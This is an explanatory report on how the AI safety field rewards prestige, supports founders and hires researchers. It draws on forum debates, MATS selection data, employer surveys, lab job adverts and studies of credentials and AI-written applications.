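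Vaughan's list complicates the claim that prestige makes people timid. The fashionable areas in 2018 were poorly understood and offered little feedback, and Vaughan objected that people were neglecting established fields where they knew how to get results. Ambitious members of the community could win esteem by joining a speculative field that most outsiders had never heard of, so prestige inside a small movement can draw people towards risk. On Vaughan's account, it discourages them from disagreeing with the movement or doing useful work that the movement finds dull.

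Geoffrey Miller replied to freedomandutility that status follows impact quite closely. In Miller's experience, people who wrote influential books, changed policy or reached a wide audience got the respect they deserved. But most of these examples involve reaching an audience, and a large audience brings esteem whether or not the work does much good. Miller granted that reducing suffering is harder to measure than changing minds. Another participant could think of almost as many prominent people who broke the pattern as fitted it, and wondered how to study the question less subjectively.

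### Do founders lack esteem?

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, replied to Kidd that founding an organisation is already "pretty high status", at least once it seems to be going well. People admire Apollo Research's founders because Apollo exists and does good work. Someone deciding whether to start an organisation has to weigh that admiration against the more likely outcome, that the project fails and few people hear of it. The pursuit of esteem could therefore discourage people from becoming founders even if founders as a group are highly regarded. The forum user freedomandutility agreed with another user that visible results earn more credit than long shots that were worth trying.

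Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, made a narrower version of Kidd's complaint. He thought Kidd felt the problem more than other executives because the community undervalues work that multiplies other people's efforts, which gave MATS more trouble hiring. But he saw nothing odd in research-minded founders getting the credit, since most AI safety organisations exist to produce research and their leaders should understand it. This fits the forum list, in which operations staff have low status but heads of organisations do not.

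A field-builder who commented on *AI safety undervalues founders* said the community applies a double standard. It is happy for people to do safety research because the work is interesting or prestigious, but expects people who build organisations to ignore prestige and do what needs doing out of commitment. The commenter knew quite a few competent builders who had given up on the field.

Even if founders deserve more esteem, encouraging more people to become founders could go badly, because market forces won't close a charity that achieves nothing. Nanda pointed out that founders have to keep making hard judgements without a mentor to defer to, and often get no feedback from reality when they are wrong. Nanda therefore didn't want to promote founding to people new to the field, and struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one very experienced co-founder. Kidd agreed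 that strong researchers should lead research organisations, but thought people could learn to found other kinds of organisations on the job.

Another commenter said that, without a market, founders would be guided by donors, the big AI companies, and prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area, which the companies largely shape because they employ so many safety researchers. Founders who mainly want to build something large would tend to build what donors and the companies already want. The commenter had more hope for reluctant founders, who see research that needs doing and build a team because they can't do it alone. If that is right, giving founders more prestige could attract the people most likely to be guided by it.

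### When approval replaces the goal

Someone can also drift towards safe work without caring about status. *The gap between prestige and impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how people replace a large goal with one that is easier to check. For example, a programmer who wants to learn to build great software tries to write code that a supervisor will praise. This works well if the supervisor is a good judge. But someone who wants to help make AI safe may end up doing whatever other effective altruists find impressive. Joining an established line of research impresses them immediately, while starting a new one may confuse them.

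Counting published papers can mislead researchers in the same way, because they will favour questions that lead quickly to a paper. The post also gives the example of somebody who tries to reach a powerful position in the US government to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Getting there may require doing some harm, and the later good may not make up for it. Ngo's advice to build career capital carries this risk whenever the benefit is supposed to come at the end.

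One MATS mentor spent a three-month internship in 2017 mostly thinking about AI safety, produced a few blog posts, and believed that this had encouraged deeper thinking later on. At a recent MATS poster session, the mentor thought most of the projects looked shallow. Even when mentors want fellows to think carefully, a project that strangers can understand does more for a fellow's career. The mentor had begun choosing fellows who seemed happy to spend the whole programme thinking, even if they produced nothing by the end. Kidd noted that 75% of the previous cohort had won a six-month extension, so the pressure to impress might be weaker than it looked.

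The post recommends stepping back regularly to check that the substitute still serves the real goal. A reader objected that some achievements take years of sustained effort, and that a person who keeps reconsidering may never reach them. The reader also thought that effective altruists sometimes put off committing to, say, a job in a government department because it would mean leaving the movement behind. In that case the problem is the wish to belong, and frequent reassessment could become another way to put off the decision.

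Organisations use substitutes too when they recruit. Kabir Kumar, who wrote *Prestige Maxing is Killing the AI Safety Field*, told a reader that the complaint was about companies and training programmes recruiting people who looked good over people likely to solve the problem. The reader had asked whether Kumar meant that people water down their opinions for outsiders, or that they do elaborate research to please their peers when they could be lobbying in Washington. Kumar thought both of those were bad too.

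Kumar later decided that this was happening less than he had thought. Organisations did take on unusual people without impressive records, and some of them did well, but the organisations seldom publicised this. They were also bad at publicising valuable programmes that anyone could join. If his later view is right, some people rule themselves out because they only hear about recruits from famous employers and universities. Organisations could easily fix that by saying more about the others.

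### How many people start organisations

Many people have started AI safety organisations despite these pressures. By September 2025, at least 68 groups were doing technical AI safety work, including university groups and teams inside large companies, and about 45 more worked on policy, advocacy and related subjects. The number of technical groups had grown by about 24% a year since 2010, and their staff by about 21% a year. Nearly two-thirds of the technical groups were founded in 2022 or later.

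These figures are rough because the count relied on online searches and guesses about staff numbers, listed one organisation twice and missed several Chinese groups. Anyone searching in 2025 would also have found surviving organisations more easily than ones that had closed, which exaggerates the growth. Still, staff growth of 21% is close to the 1.25-fold growth Kidd reported. The number of groups has kept pace with the number of people, so founders don't look especially scarce compared with researchers.

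MATS alumni start organisations fairly often. MATS reported in 2026 that 10% of those who finished before 2025 had co-founded AI safety startups that were still active. Kidd has also used the 10% figure for alumni who founded "AI safety orgs or teams", a looser category because a team can belong to an existing organisation. Some alumni may have co-founded the same organisation, so there may be fewer new organisations than founders. The startups MATS lists include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Timaeus, which does interpretability research.

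Kidd said MATS had done little to bring this about beyond giving a short talk in each programme and inviting interested fellows to chat, and that most of the founders had probably been interested already. A rate of one in ten doesn't suggest that fear for their reputations kept the group from trying anything. But all of these people had a well-known fellowship behind them and could probably have found a job if their project failed, so the figure doesn't measure how many people without that protection gave up on an idea.

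### When too many people gamble

General encouragement to take risks can also mislead people. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* models one common gamble, leaving a job to apply for posts at existing AI safety organisations. Its example is Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-30s who donates about 10% of her income.

Suppose each application costs Alice $2,000 in lost income, and she would value a job in AI safety at $100,000 more than her present one, counting pay and the satisfaction of working on the problem directly. Applying is worthwhile for her if each application has more than a 2% chance of leading to an offer. At exactly 2%, twelve applications give her roughly a one-in-five chance of a job. It can therefore be reasonable for Alice to begin a search that will probably fail.

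The field may still be worse off. If Alice gets the job, she adds only the difference between her work and that of the person who would otherwise have been hired. Charities also lose the donations that she and all the unsuccessful applicants stop making while they search.

In a later version of the model, how much Alice adds depends on how unequal the candidates are. If good candidates are fairly common and the best aren't dramatically better than the rest, a larger pool improves both the person hired and the runner-up, and the gap between them hardly changes. If a few candidates are worth vastly more than everyone else, a larger pool is more likely to contain one of them, and somebody who beats thousands of rivals for a job may well be one.

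Even in the second case, too many people may apply. With one set of assumed figures, the field did best with about 11,600 applicants, but individuals had reason to keep applying until there were more than 178,000. Nobody has measured how unequal the candidates are, so the size of that gap is only illustrative. But it is plausible that too many people apply, because the organisations that encourage applications don't bear the burden of the failed ones.

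The researcher in the first example had too little reason to gamble because the project wouldn't otherwise exist, whereas Alice has too much because she is competing for a job that somebody will fill anyway. The model leaves out founders because they usually resemble the researcher, although they do compete with each other for donors and staff. For people in Alice's position, the model supports testing their prospects before they commit, such as by applying for a few jobs before resigning, or by asking for a grant to cover the move and treating a refusal as a reason to stay put.

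### Paying people to take risks

Some effective altruists have proposed insurance or pension funds for people who take career risks to do good, or even a basic income for founders. Critics answered that people should save up before taking a risk. They didn't want to support middle-class people in rich countries with money that could save lives elsewhere, unless their project was good enough for a grant.

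If one project in ten succeeds and each takes six months to test, a person needs enough savings to live on for three and a half years to have a better-than-even chance of at least one success. Few people have saved that much before mid-career. The two sides nearly agreed on an experiment in which a donor would support about ten chosen people to work on whatever they thought best.

A tougher objection was that if no donor will pay for a project, its founder should treat that as a sign to do something else. This would screen out many bad ideas, as well as some of the harmful ones that worry people who cite the unilateralist's curse. But it assumes that donors can recognise a good project when it looks strange, which critics of prestige doubt.

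### What incubators have achieved

Incubators give people starting organisations training, contacts, co-founders and sometimes money. Kidd wants more of them for AI safety, along with more podcast interviews with founders, grant rounds for new organisations and events where founders can meet donors. Some of this has happened. In *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026) announced a public list of incubators, investors and other help for founders, largely at Kidd's suggestion. Kidd also speaks from experience, and would probably have struggled to expand MATS without the contacts made at a workshop in the winter of 2021–22.

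The charity Ambitious Impact has run the Charity Entrepreneurship incubator since 2018, mostly for work in global health and animal welfare. Its staff research promising ideas, then match them with founders during an eight-week course. In Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), the chief executive, Samantha Kagel, said the programme looks for grit and a determined focus on impact more than visible credentials. About 85% of participants get funding for their first year. About a quarter of the organisations close within two years, and Kagel thought a higher closure rate could be useful.

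This arrangement removes much of the personal risk. Participants don't have to find an idea alone or live on savings for long, and if their charity never starts, the programme can help them find other work. It also makes some failures respectable. The Maternal Health Initiative closed after its founders collected their own data and found that the evidence for their approach didn't hold up in practice. Kagel was fairly happy with that result and more troubled by organisations that do middling work for years.

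The incubator's own record is harder to judge. Giving What We Can reports in *AIM* that the incubator's charities have raised over $68 million, but it knew of no direct evaluation of the programme by the specialist charity evaluators it relies on. The model may also transfer poorly to AI safety. A charity that teaches hospitals to care for premature babies can count how many survive and close if too few do, but AI safety groups have no comparable number they can use to decide when to stop.

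Ambitious Impact also ran a programme for profit-making startups whose founders promised half the proceeds of any sale to effective charities. *AIM's Founding to Give Program* (Baas, T.K. and Ambitious Impact, 2026) reports that two rounds drew more than 3,000 applications and produced 38 founders and 24 startups. The organisation then ended the programme to concentrate on charities. Before joining, the median founder estimated a 65–75% chance of starting something within three years without the programme. It seems to have changed founders' giving more than their willingness to take risks, since they said they would otherwise have donated about 10% of the proceeds. The programme accepted roughly one applicant in eighty, and Baas and colleagues thought that some founders joined partly for the signal that selection would send, which suggests that an incubator set up to help people take risks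 can itself become a credential.

In AI safety, Catalyze Impact ran a pilot incubator in London in the winter of 2024–25, and later said that a number of the eleven participating organisations had received initial funding. Its plan, *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, had set more demanding targets. These relied on the approval of donors, reviewers and peers, because no direct measure of safety was available. At least 30% of the organisations were to raise over $1 million within a year, and each participant was to make at least 20 contacts they could comfortably ask for a favour. As a sign of good research, the group might also present four papers at leading conferences.

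One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* thought that incubators were a poor way to find neglected work for much the same reason. The commenter argued that circulating a pitch and collecting feedback teaches a founder what the field already believes, and produces a fifth company that tests AI models when the field needs something nobody has thought of. Kidd disagreed, arguing that only three or four decent-sized organisations were testing models for safety, which left plenty of room for more, and that many funders had long lists of things they wished someone would build.

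MATS opened its own programme for founders in autumn 2026. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* argues that there are more promising ideas than "general managers" to take them on, and that funding is growing faster than the field can spend it. MATS says it gives fellows $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. This support removes some of the personal risk. Some mentors welcome people from a wide range of backgrounds, but one asks for either a strong record of running AI safety projects or impressive experience elsewhere, such as five years at a top consultancy with faster promotion than usual. The first group finished on December 4, 2026, too recently for anyone to know what its members will build.

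## What hiring decisions rest on now

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. According to these interviews, employers give the most weight to a calibrated reference from someone who has worked with the candidate, and less to degrees, publications and job interviews.

### Why a trusted reference beats a credential

Many able junior researchers want to enter the field, but it has few senior researchers to supervise them, and each can take on only so many before the work suffers. An organisation with two senior researchers who can each supervise three people has six junior places, however much money it raises. A weak hire takes up one of those places and a lot of a senior researcher's time. Organisations therefore become extremely selective and look for people who need almost no supervision.

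Such an employer most needs to know whether a candidate can choose a sensible question and pursue it alone. A PhD isn't proof of this, because the supervisor may have chosen the question. A paper may have six authors, which makes it hard to tell what the candidate contributed, and an interviewer sees the candidate for only an hour or so. Someone who has worked with the candidate for several months has watched them choose questions and pursue them.

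Employers also have to know how to interpret the praise. The people MATS interviewed gave little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A stranger can exaggerate without consequence, but employers will discount the next recommendation from a well-known AI safety researcher who oversells someone.

The pattern has exceptions. Some large organisations had supervisors to spare, but internal limits on staff numbers kept them from hiring. The leading AI companies mostly choose their own engineers, who already know the code, for jobs building safety measures into products. A fellowship helps less in getting those jobs.

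Interviewees also expected AI to raise hiring standards. Juniors often accept badly designed code from AI tools that experienced engineers would catch, and somebody then has to rewrite it. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They now mainly want people who can quickly run experiments within an established line of research, but most of the technical organisations expected people who can start new lines to become more valuable within two years. If they are right, employers will soon have a stronger reason to look for the original thinkers that critics of prestige say they miss.

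MATS chose which organisations to approach, and one person conducted and analysed all the interviews, so the results are impressions rather than measurements. MATS also benefits if employers think fellowships are important, though interviewees also criticised them. Some complained that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted trials of just four weeks, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

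### How fellowships became a route into jobs

During a fellowship, a mentor can watch someone work for months, and MATS and its donors pay most of the cost. At the end, the mentor can hire the fellow or recommend them to a colleague. An employer who hires this way also relies on the fellowship's admissions process, which has become much harder to get through.

The 4.3% acceptance rate that Kidd cited for summer 2025, down from 33% in summer 2022, counts everyone who submitted the first stage of an application. About 7% of those who completed every stage got in. MATS has also become more selective about mentors, accepting all who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026.

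MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants for summer 2026, and its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows where the rest dropped out. A language model screened out about a tenth of the 2,203 applicants. Language models then scored the rest against written criteria, which removed another 1,187. For experimental research, research skills made up half the score, technical ability 35%, and soft skills such as communication 15%. Only 804 people went on to apply to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them. Nearly two-thirds of applicants were therefore eliminated before any mentor considered them.

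References seem to have helped, though less than the interviews would suggest. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and 7.2% of everyone else. Part of this gap arises because MATS collected references at the second stage, so people who dropped out earlier often had none. Without the 412 applicants who had no classified referee, the figures are 19.6% and 8.9%. Applicants who knew someone at an AI safety organisation had probably also done more relevant work. Among those who reached the mentors in experimental research, having a referee at an AI safety organisation was only slightly better than chance at predicting whether mentors ranked them.

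Of the 189 people whom mentors ranked, 140 had no referee at an AI safety organisation, so applicants can get into MATS without one. But these figures don't directly test what employers told MATS. They record where a referee worked, and not what the referee wrote or whether the mentor knew them. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that the type of referee didn't help predict mentors' later ratings of performance once reviewers' scores were taken into account.

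### What employers ask for

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), an 80,000 Hours survey of people who run organisations in the field, is more encouraging to newcomers. Several respondents said that talented people, or those with one to three years' experience in a relevant skill, might need only a fellowship or a course from BlueDot, a training organisation, before they could get a job. One to three years of policy experience was also enough for someone to be useful in AI policy. The hardest people to find were good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI.

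This conflicts less with the MATS interviews than it seems to, because the advice about short courses excluded technical research, the interviews' main subject. Respondents also strongly recommended publishing projects, blog posts or videos so that employers could see what a person can do. Published work gives an employer some of the information a trusted reference would, and a person can produce it without knowing anyone in the field.

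BlueDot spoke to hiring managers at more than ten organisations and came to similar conclusions. The managers wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared about the risks from AI. Few candidates have five years' experience in AI safety, so employers accept a strong record on similar projects elsewhere. BlueDot adds that employers see its course as a strong signal of motivation, though it has an interest in saying so because it recruits students.

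Some people disagree with the advice to publish. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months of trying to move from freelance web design into AI safety. Marais redesigned websites for two AI safety organisations unpaid, took courses, went to events and treated paid work almost as a side project, but had no paid contract in the field by June. People had repeatedly told Marais to write in public, which seemed to Marais a poor use of time for someone skilled in, say, operations. Ben West, who was trying to hire such people, agreed, because he thought candidates should show they are good at the job they want, which usually doesn't involve writing.

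West also had trouble advertising for "highly skilled" generalists. Asking applicants to judge their own skill selects for confidence, while asking whether they have done the same job before excludes people who could learn it. West said that asking trusted acquaintances for names works well, but "means I don't hire from outside my circle".

An analysis of 3,654 AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board, from March 2023 to March 2026, counted the skill tags on each. It also looked separately at 349 leadership posts, identified by words such as "Head" or "Director" in the title.

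| Skill tag | All postings | Leadership postings |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 8.6% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 2.9% |
| Operations | 19.2% | 35.5% |
| Information security | 18.7% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | 52.4% |

The operations figures are somewhat too high because that tag also covered strategy until mid-2024. At the big AI companies, information security was the most common tag, appearing on 49% of postings.

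The tags show what kind of work organisations advertise, but they reveal almost nothing about credentials. A research tag can belong to a job that requires a PhD or to one that would suit a self-taught programmer. The figures also don't show that leaders can do without a research background, because each posting is tagged only for its main skills and organisations fill many senior posts without advertising them. The figures do show that organisations advertise many jobs for managers and operations staff, in a field that Kidd and others accuse of undervaluing such people.

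### From application to offer

According to METR's *Careers* page, most candidates go through some combination of a coding screen, one or more work tests (sample tasks that resemble the job), technical and behavioural interviews, and finally a trial at the office that typically lasts about two days. METR pays for the tests and the trial where visa rules and other restrictions allow, and covers travel and lodging.

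Applicants described much longer processes in 25 interviews published in 2026. Eighteen interviewees were experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety, with an average of 15 years' work experience, and seven were organisation leaders or recruiters. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests that took eight hours in total, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. Another reached the final interview after weeks of tests and found that the interviewer hadn't seen the earlier work.

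One organisation received 670 applications for a single post in special projects. Recruiters reportedly spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each application. Reading all 670 would take 56 hours at five minutes each. It would take less than six hours at 30 seconds each, but in that time a recruiter could hardly notice more than a familiar employer, university or fellowship.

Many of those applicants may be good enough. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people in a round who looked qualified to go further. Yet other posts stayed empty for months, and interviewees described employers who would rather leave a post unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person. Some contrasted this caution with the field's willingness to take risks in grantmaking. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since a funder can decline to renew a failed grant more easily than an employer can dismiss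 someone. But an employer who believes there are only a few years left to make AI safe should also count an empty post as a serious loss.

### When employers can't read a record

Experienced outsiders often have credentials that are highly valued in their own professions. Three organisations admitted they had trouble judging such credentials, and nine candidates didn't know which signals employers were looking for. One candidate with ten years' experience in product development was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count.

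Several recruiters instead asked questions that favoured people already in the community. Five people on the hiring side described asking about values in ways that depended on which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had joined or whether they used the right vocabulary. Candidates learn these things mainly by spending time in the community, so a well-connected student might do better than an excellent hospital manager.

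Employers have a reason to ask about commitment. According to BlueDot, the organisations it spoke to have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries at big technology companies, so they want people who won't leave for better pay. One commenter on Marais's essay distinguished knowing the field from believing in its purpose. Someone can understand a company's product well and still leave for a better job. Years spent in the community might predict who will stay, though the same commenter doubted that employers needed so much evidence of commitment from a web designer or a personnel manager.

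MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* finds that the number of types of AI safety activity on an application predicted selection barely better than chance. Agreement with MATS about which risks from AI matter most was a better predictor. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the fifth that agreed most, compared with 3.8% in the fifth that agreed least. MATS may be selecting people who understand the subject or favouring people who have learned the accepted view, but these figures don't show which.

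Stereotypes can also keep outsiders away. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, said several people in AI safety had described former officials as too rigid and rule-bound. Yet employers in the 80,000 Hours survey found people with policy experience hard to recruit, and employers interviewed by MATS said direct government experience was one of the main things candidates for governance jobs lacked.

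The 25 interviews can't show how common any of this is. Most of the professionals volunteered after reading an earlier article about problems with recruitment, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to come forward. The interviewers didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking, or compare them with applicants in other competitive fields. The recruiters' admissions are more persuasive than the complaints, since recruiters had less reason to exaggerate their own failings.

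The long search is hard even on people who eventually succeed. At least three of the professionals had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and seven had felt they couldn't go on. A field that expects months of unpaid work as proof of commitment will tend to get people who can afford it, and that expectation makes changing careers a larger personal risk for everyone else.

### Do the main AI companies require a PhD?

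Hiring decisions for most safety jobs don't rest on credentials. According to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of the company's technical staff have PhDs, about half had no previous machine learning experience, and some never went to college. Anthropic tells applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumés.

OpenAI's requirements vary from team to team, but jobs that don't require a degree still have demanding criteria. Its advert *Researcher, Alignment* lists a "PhD or equivalent experience in research" among the qualities of a suitable candidate. *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, an advert for a senior post, describes a higher degree as "nice to have but not required" but asks for at least four years in AI security testing or a related field. *Researcher, Alignment Science* mentions no degree and suggests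 mathematics or programming contests as evidence of ability. *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* doesn't mention one either, and welcomes people who have never worked on safety.

Google DeepMind states its minimum requirements more formally. Google's *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026) requires a PhD or equivalent practical experience. DeepMind (2026) requires the same of a senior staff scientist working on the safety of its Gemini models, plus six years' experience and at least one scientific publication. But when DeepMind (2026) advertised in June for a research scientist to work on loss of control over AI, it required only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) has the same minimum.

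DeepMind once had a reputation for caring more about credentials than its rivals. In an older discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, several people said it didn't hire research scientists without PhDs and gave its research engineers less freedom to lead projects. A DeepMind researcher replied that the rule had always allowed for equivalent experience, and knew of two engineers who were leading safety projects. The researcher thought people with PhDs led more often because they were usually better at it. The June advert shows that at least one research scientist post is now formally open to people with only a first degree.

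Minimum requirements don't show whom a company picks from thousands of applicants. Anthropic doesn't require a PhD, yet about half its technical staff have one. Applicants without a doctorate may also face more competitors who have one. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that the share of applicants educated to doctoral level rose from 20% to 28% over four successive cohorts before the summer 2026 round.

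### Applications that AI can write

Language models have removed most of the effort that once made a carefully tailored cover letter a useful signal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the effect on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs. Before language models became common, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better improved a programmer's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Well-tailored proposals also predicted who would finish the job. Once the models were common, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish.

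Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written proposals carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they were at a disadvantage when employers had little besides price to judge by.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website after it introduced a tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which letters the tool had written. Employers turned to the website's reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. That shift favours established workers over newcomers. It may not have helped employers much either, since Galdin and Silbert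 found that reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages.

Both papers use data from one website, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. AI safety employers also rarely hire based only on a letter and a price. Weaker written signals hurt them most at the first sift, when a recruiter has hundreds of applications and a few minutes for each. If they respond as employers on Freelancer.com did, they will rely even more on references and famous names, and outsiders will find it harder to get an interview.

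MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detector flagged at least one answer as AI-written for 37% of the applicants it checked. In one question, applicants explained which risks from AI they thought most important. Mentors ranked 9.7% of those whose answers looked human and 5.1% of those whose answers looked AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, especially with people who use AI to correct their English, and MATS couldn't tell whether reviewers were penalising AI text or the answers were worse.

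Take-home tests are vulnerable too. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that reviewers flagged 24 of 393 people for misusing AI on a test of research judgement. They averaged 64, the same as people in the top grade, but mentors ranked only three of them, compared with 26 of the 55 in the top grade, so catching the misuse made a large difference. Nobody knows how many other cases went unnoticed. Recruiters elsewhere have met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their own résumés.

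Anthropic asks applicants to write their own first drafts, then lets them use its model, Claude, to improve the wording. Its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) bars candidates from using AI in take-home assessments or live interviews unless the company allows it. Such a rule is easier to enforce in person, which makes a trial like METR's more attractive to employers. But even if the employer pays candidates and covers their expenses, people who need a visa or can't get time off from another job will find it hard to attend a trial that lasts several days.

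## Whether credentials and other signals predict good work

Employers who can test people directly need credentials less. *Identifying Talent without Credentialing In EA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for such testing and counts past jobs as credentials along with degrees. A charity that hires only people whom Google would hire has to compete with Google for each of them. It might do better to hire a programmer from a state university who has done good open-source work. Some qualities also have no credential, such as the willingness to keep a dangerous finding secret when publishing it would help one's career.

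Finding talent through short tests seems to be hard. If a two-hour exam could pick out good programmers at 18, Google could test school-leavers, train the best for six months and save them the price of a degree, but it doesn't. According to the post, charities have some advantages over companies. A company that spends two years training a novice loses its money if the novice leaves for a competitor, but a donor to two animal charities hardly minds if someone trained at one moves to the other. Research may also suit hiring on thin evidence, because a failed project only produces a paper that nobody cites, while a success could start a new field. But most of the people hired this way wouldn't work out, and employers who keep dismissing new staff get a bad reputation.

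One employer replied that a reliable work test and interview already made it possible to hire fairly confidently without much regard to credentials. A sceptic asked why, in that case, nearly every company prefers someone with a ten-year record to an equally skilled new graduate. Another commenter suggested several reasons, which the employer endorsed. If a hire goes badly, managers can defend having chosen someone with a good record, but not an unknown. Many also trust poor evidence, such as their impressions from a casual chat. Hardly anyone has ten years' experience of effective altruist research, so an employer in that field gives up little by not asking for it. And it is easier to test whether someone can build a cost-effectiveness model than whether they can run an organisation. The last two reasons apply mostly to research jobs, and much less to the many management posts that AI safety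 organisations advertise.

### Open Philanthropy's 2018 search

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran an expensive test of this approach when it recruited research analysts in 2018. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes a résumé screen, three paid remote work tests, an interview, and a three-month in-person trial. Trialists got a salary, and three months' severance if they weren't hired. Fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew. Open Philanthropy invited 17 of the 58 people who did best on the work tests to the trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of them, plus one applicant whose work tests were so good that it waived the trial.

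Its staff have said that they learned slightly more about an applicant from a master's degree than from a bachelor's, but less from either than from the work tests. They couldn't have chosen between applicants on résumés alone, since more than a hundred had very strong ones and seemed to share the organisation's aims.

The work tests had problems too. Some, which GiveWell had refined over years, seemed fair and reliable but not much like the job. A new test, in which applicants evaluated a possible grant, was closer to the job but may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas. Staff usually couldn't tell who would fit until about two months into the trial. Much of the work was new to Open Philanthropy, so it had no finished examples to show people what it wanted. Trialists found the programme stressful, and Muehlhauser didn't expect to run another on that scale soon.

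Graders marked Open Philanthropy's work tests without knowing who had written them, yet 90% of the best 58 applicants had heard about the job through several sources in the organization's existing networks. None came from cold outreach. This doesn't show that well-connected people did better, because the share among all applicants might have been just as high. But blind grading can't help people who don't apply, and Muehlhauser estimated that three of the five hires might plausibly not have applied without Open Philanthropy's encouragement.

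The hiring round also doesn't show that Open Philanthropy chose the right five, because nobody could see how the others would have done in the job. Muehlhauser suspected that several of them could have excelled.

### CVs and trial tasks at the Centre for Effective Altruism

The Centre for Effective Altruism once received 85 applications for an engineering job. It invited 48 applicants to an interview, and 45 passed. After some withdrew, 35 did a trial task, and eight passed. The Centre made three offers after a final on-site stage.

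AK. and West (2022), in *Predictors of success in hiring CEA's Full-Stack Engineer*, tested whether details on applicants' CVs predicted who got through: years of experience, highest degree, typing errors, job titles containing "senior" or "manager", and past work at one of five big technology companies, including Google and Amazon. None was a statistically significant predictor at any stage. West doubted that simple rules, such as a minimum number of years' experience, would be useful, and advised people who were unsure whether to apply to do so.

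With so few applicants, though, the study could easily have missed a useful predictor. Only seven people had worked at one of the big companies. If such experience doubled a person's chance of passing the trial task from 10% to 20%, there would be a 37% chance that exactly one of the seven passed, the same as if the experience made no difference. A study would need about 200 people with the experience and 200 without it to have a good chance of detecting such a doubling.

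The estimates for degrees are just as imprecise. The confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 2.85, so each step up, from a bachelor's to a master's or from a master's to a doctorate, might cut someone's odds of passing the trial task by four-fifths or nearly triple them. When a commenter objected that a regression adds little with so few people, West replied that the aim was only to speed up the Centre's hiring. The result is useful for that purpose, since an employer with 85 applicants can't find a reliable rule in its own data even if one exists. But it doesn't show that qualifications are worthless, and passing a trial task isn't the same as doing the job well.

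In a companion analysis, *Does participation in Effective Altruism predict success when applying to CEA?*, AK. and West (2022) studied 492 applicants for eight jobs at the Centre and found a modest link between involvement in the movement and success in applying. Applicants who reported none of the listed activities had about a 7% chance of eventually passing the trial task, compared with about 15% for those who had only attended an EA Global conference or a similar retreat. Coaching from 80,000 Hours made no significant difference, which surprised West because 80,000 Hours is somewhat selective about whom it coaches.

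Hiring managers' preferences may explain part of the conference-goers' advantage. The analysis counted everyone rejected before the trial task as having failed it, so if managers favoured conference-goers at the first sift, they would also appear to do better on the task. AK and West advised employers not to filter strongly on involvement.

### How a useful credential can look useless

Employers often judge how well a credential predicts good work by comparing the people they have already hired. This can mislead them because of range restriction. If an employer hires only people who score well on a measure, those people hardly differ on it, so it can't explain much of the difference in their work.

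Suppose applicants score from 1 to 10 on a test, with equal numbers at each score. Their performance at work equals their score plus luck, which adds three points for half of them and subtracts three for the other half. Among all applicants, the correlation between score and performance is 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. If the employer hires only people who score 8, 9 or 10, the correlation among them is 0.26. An extra point on the test still adds a point of performance, but an employer that looked only at its own staff might decide that the test was nearly useless, drop it, and start hiring people who would have scored much lower.

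A signal that predicts good work among applicants can predict worse work among the people hired, because of how the employer selected them. Google once found that employees who had done well in programming contests tended to do worse at work. *How to hire smarter than the market* (2020) suggests that Google had probably given contests too much weight in hiring.

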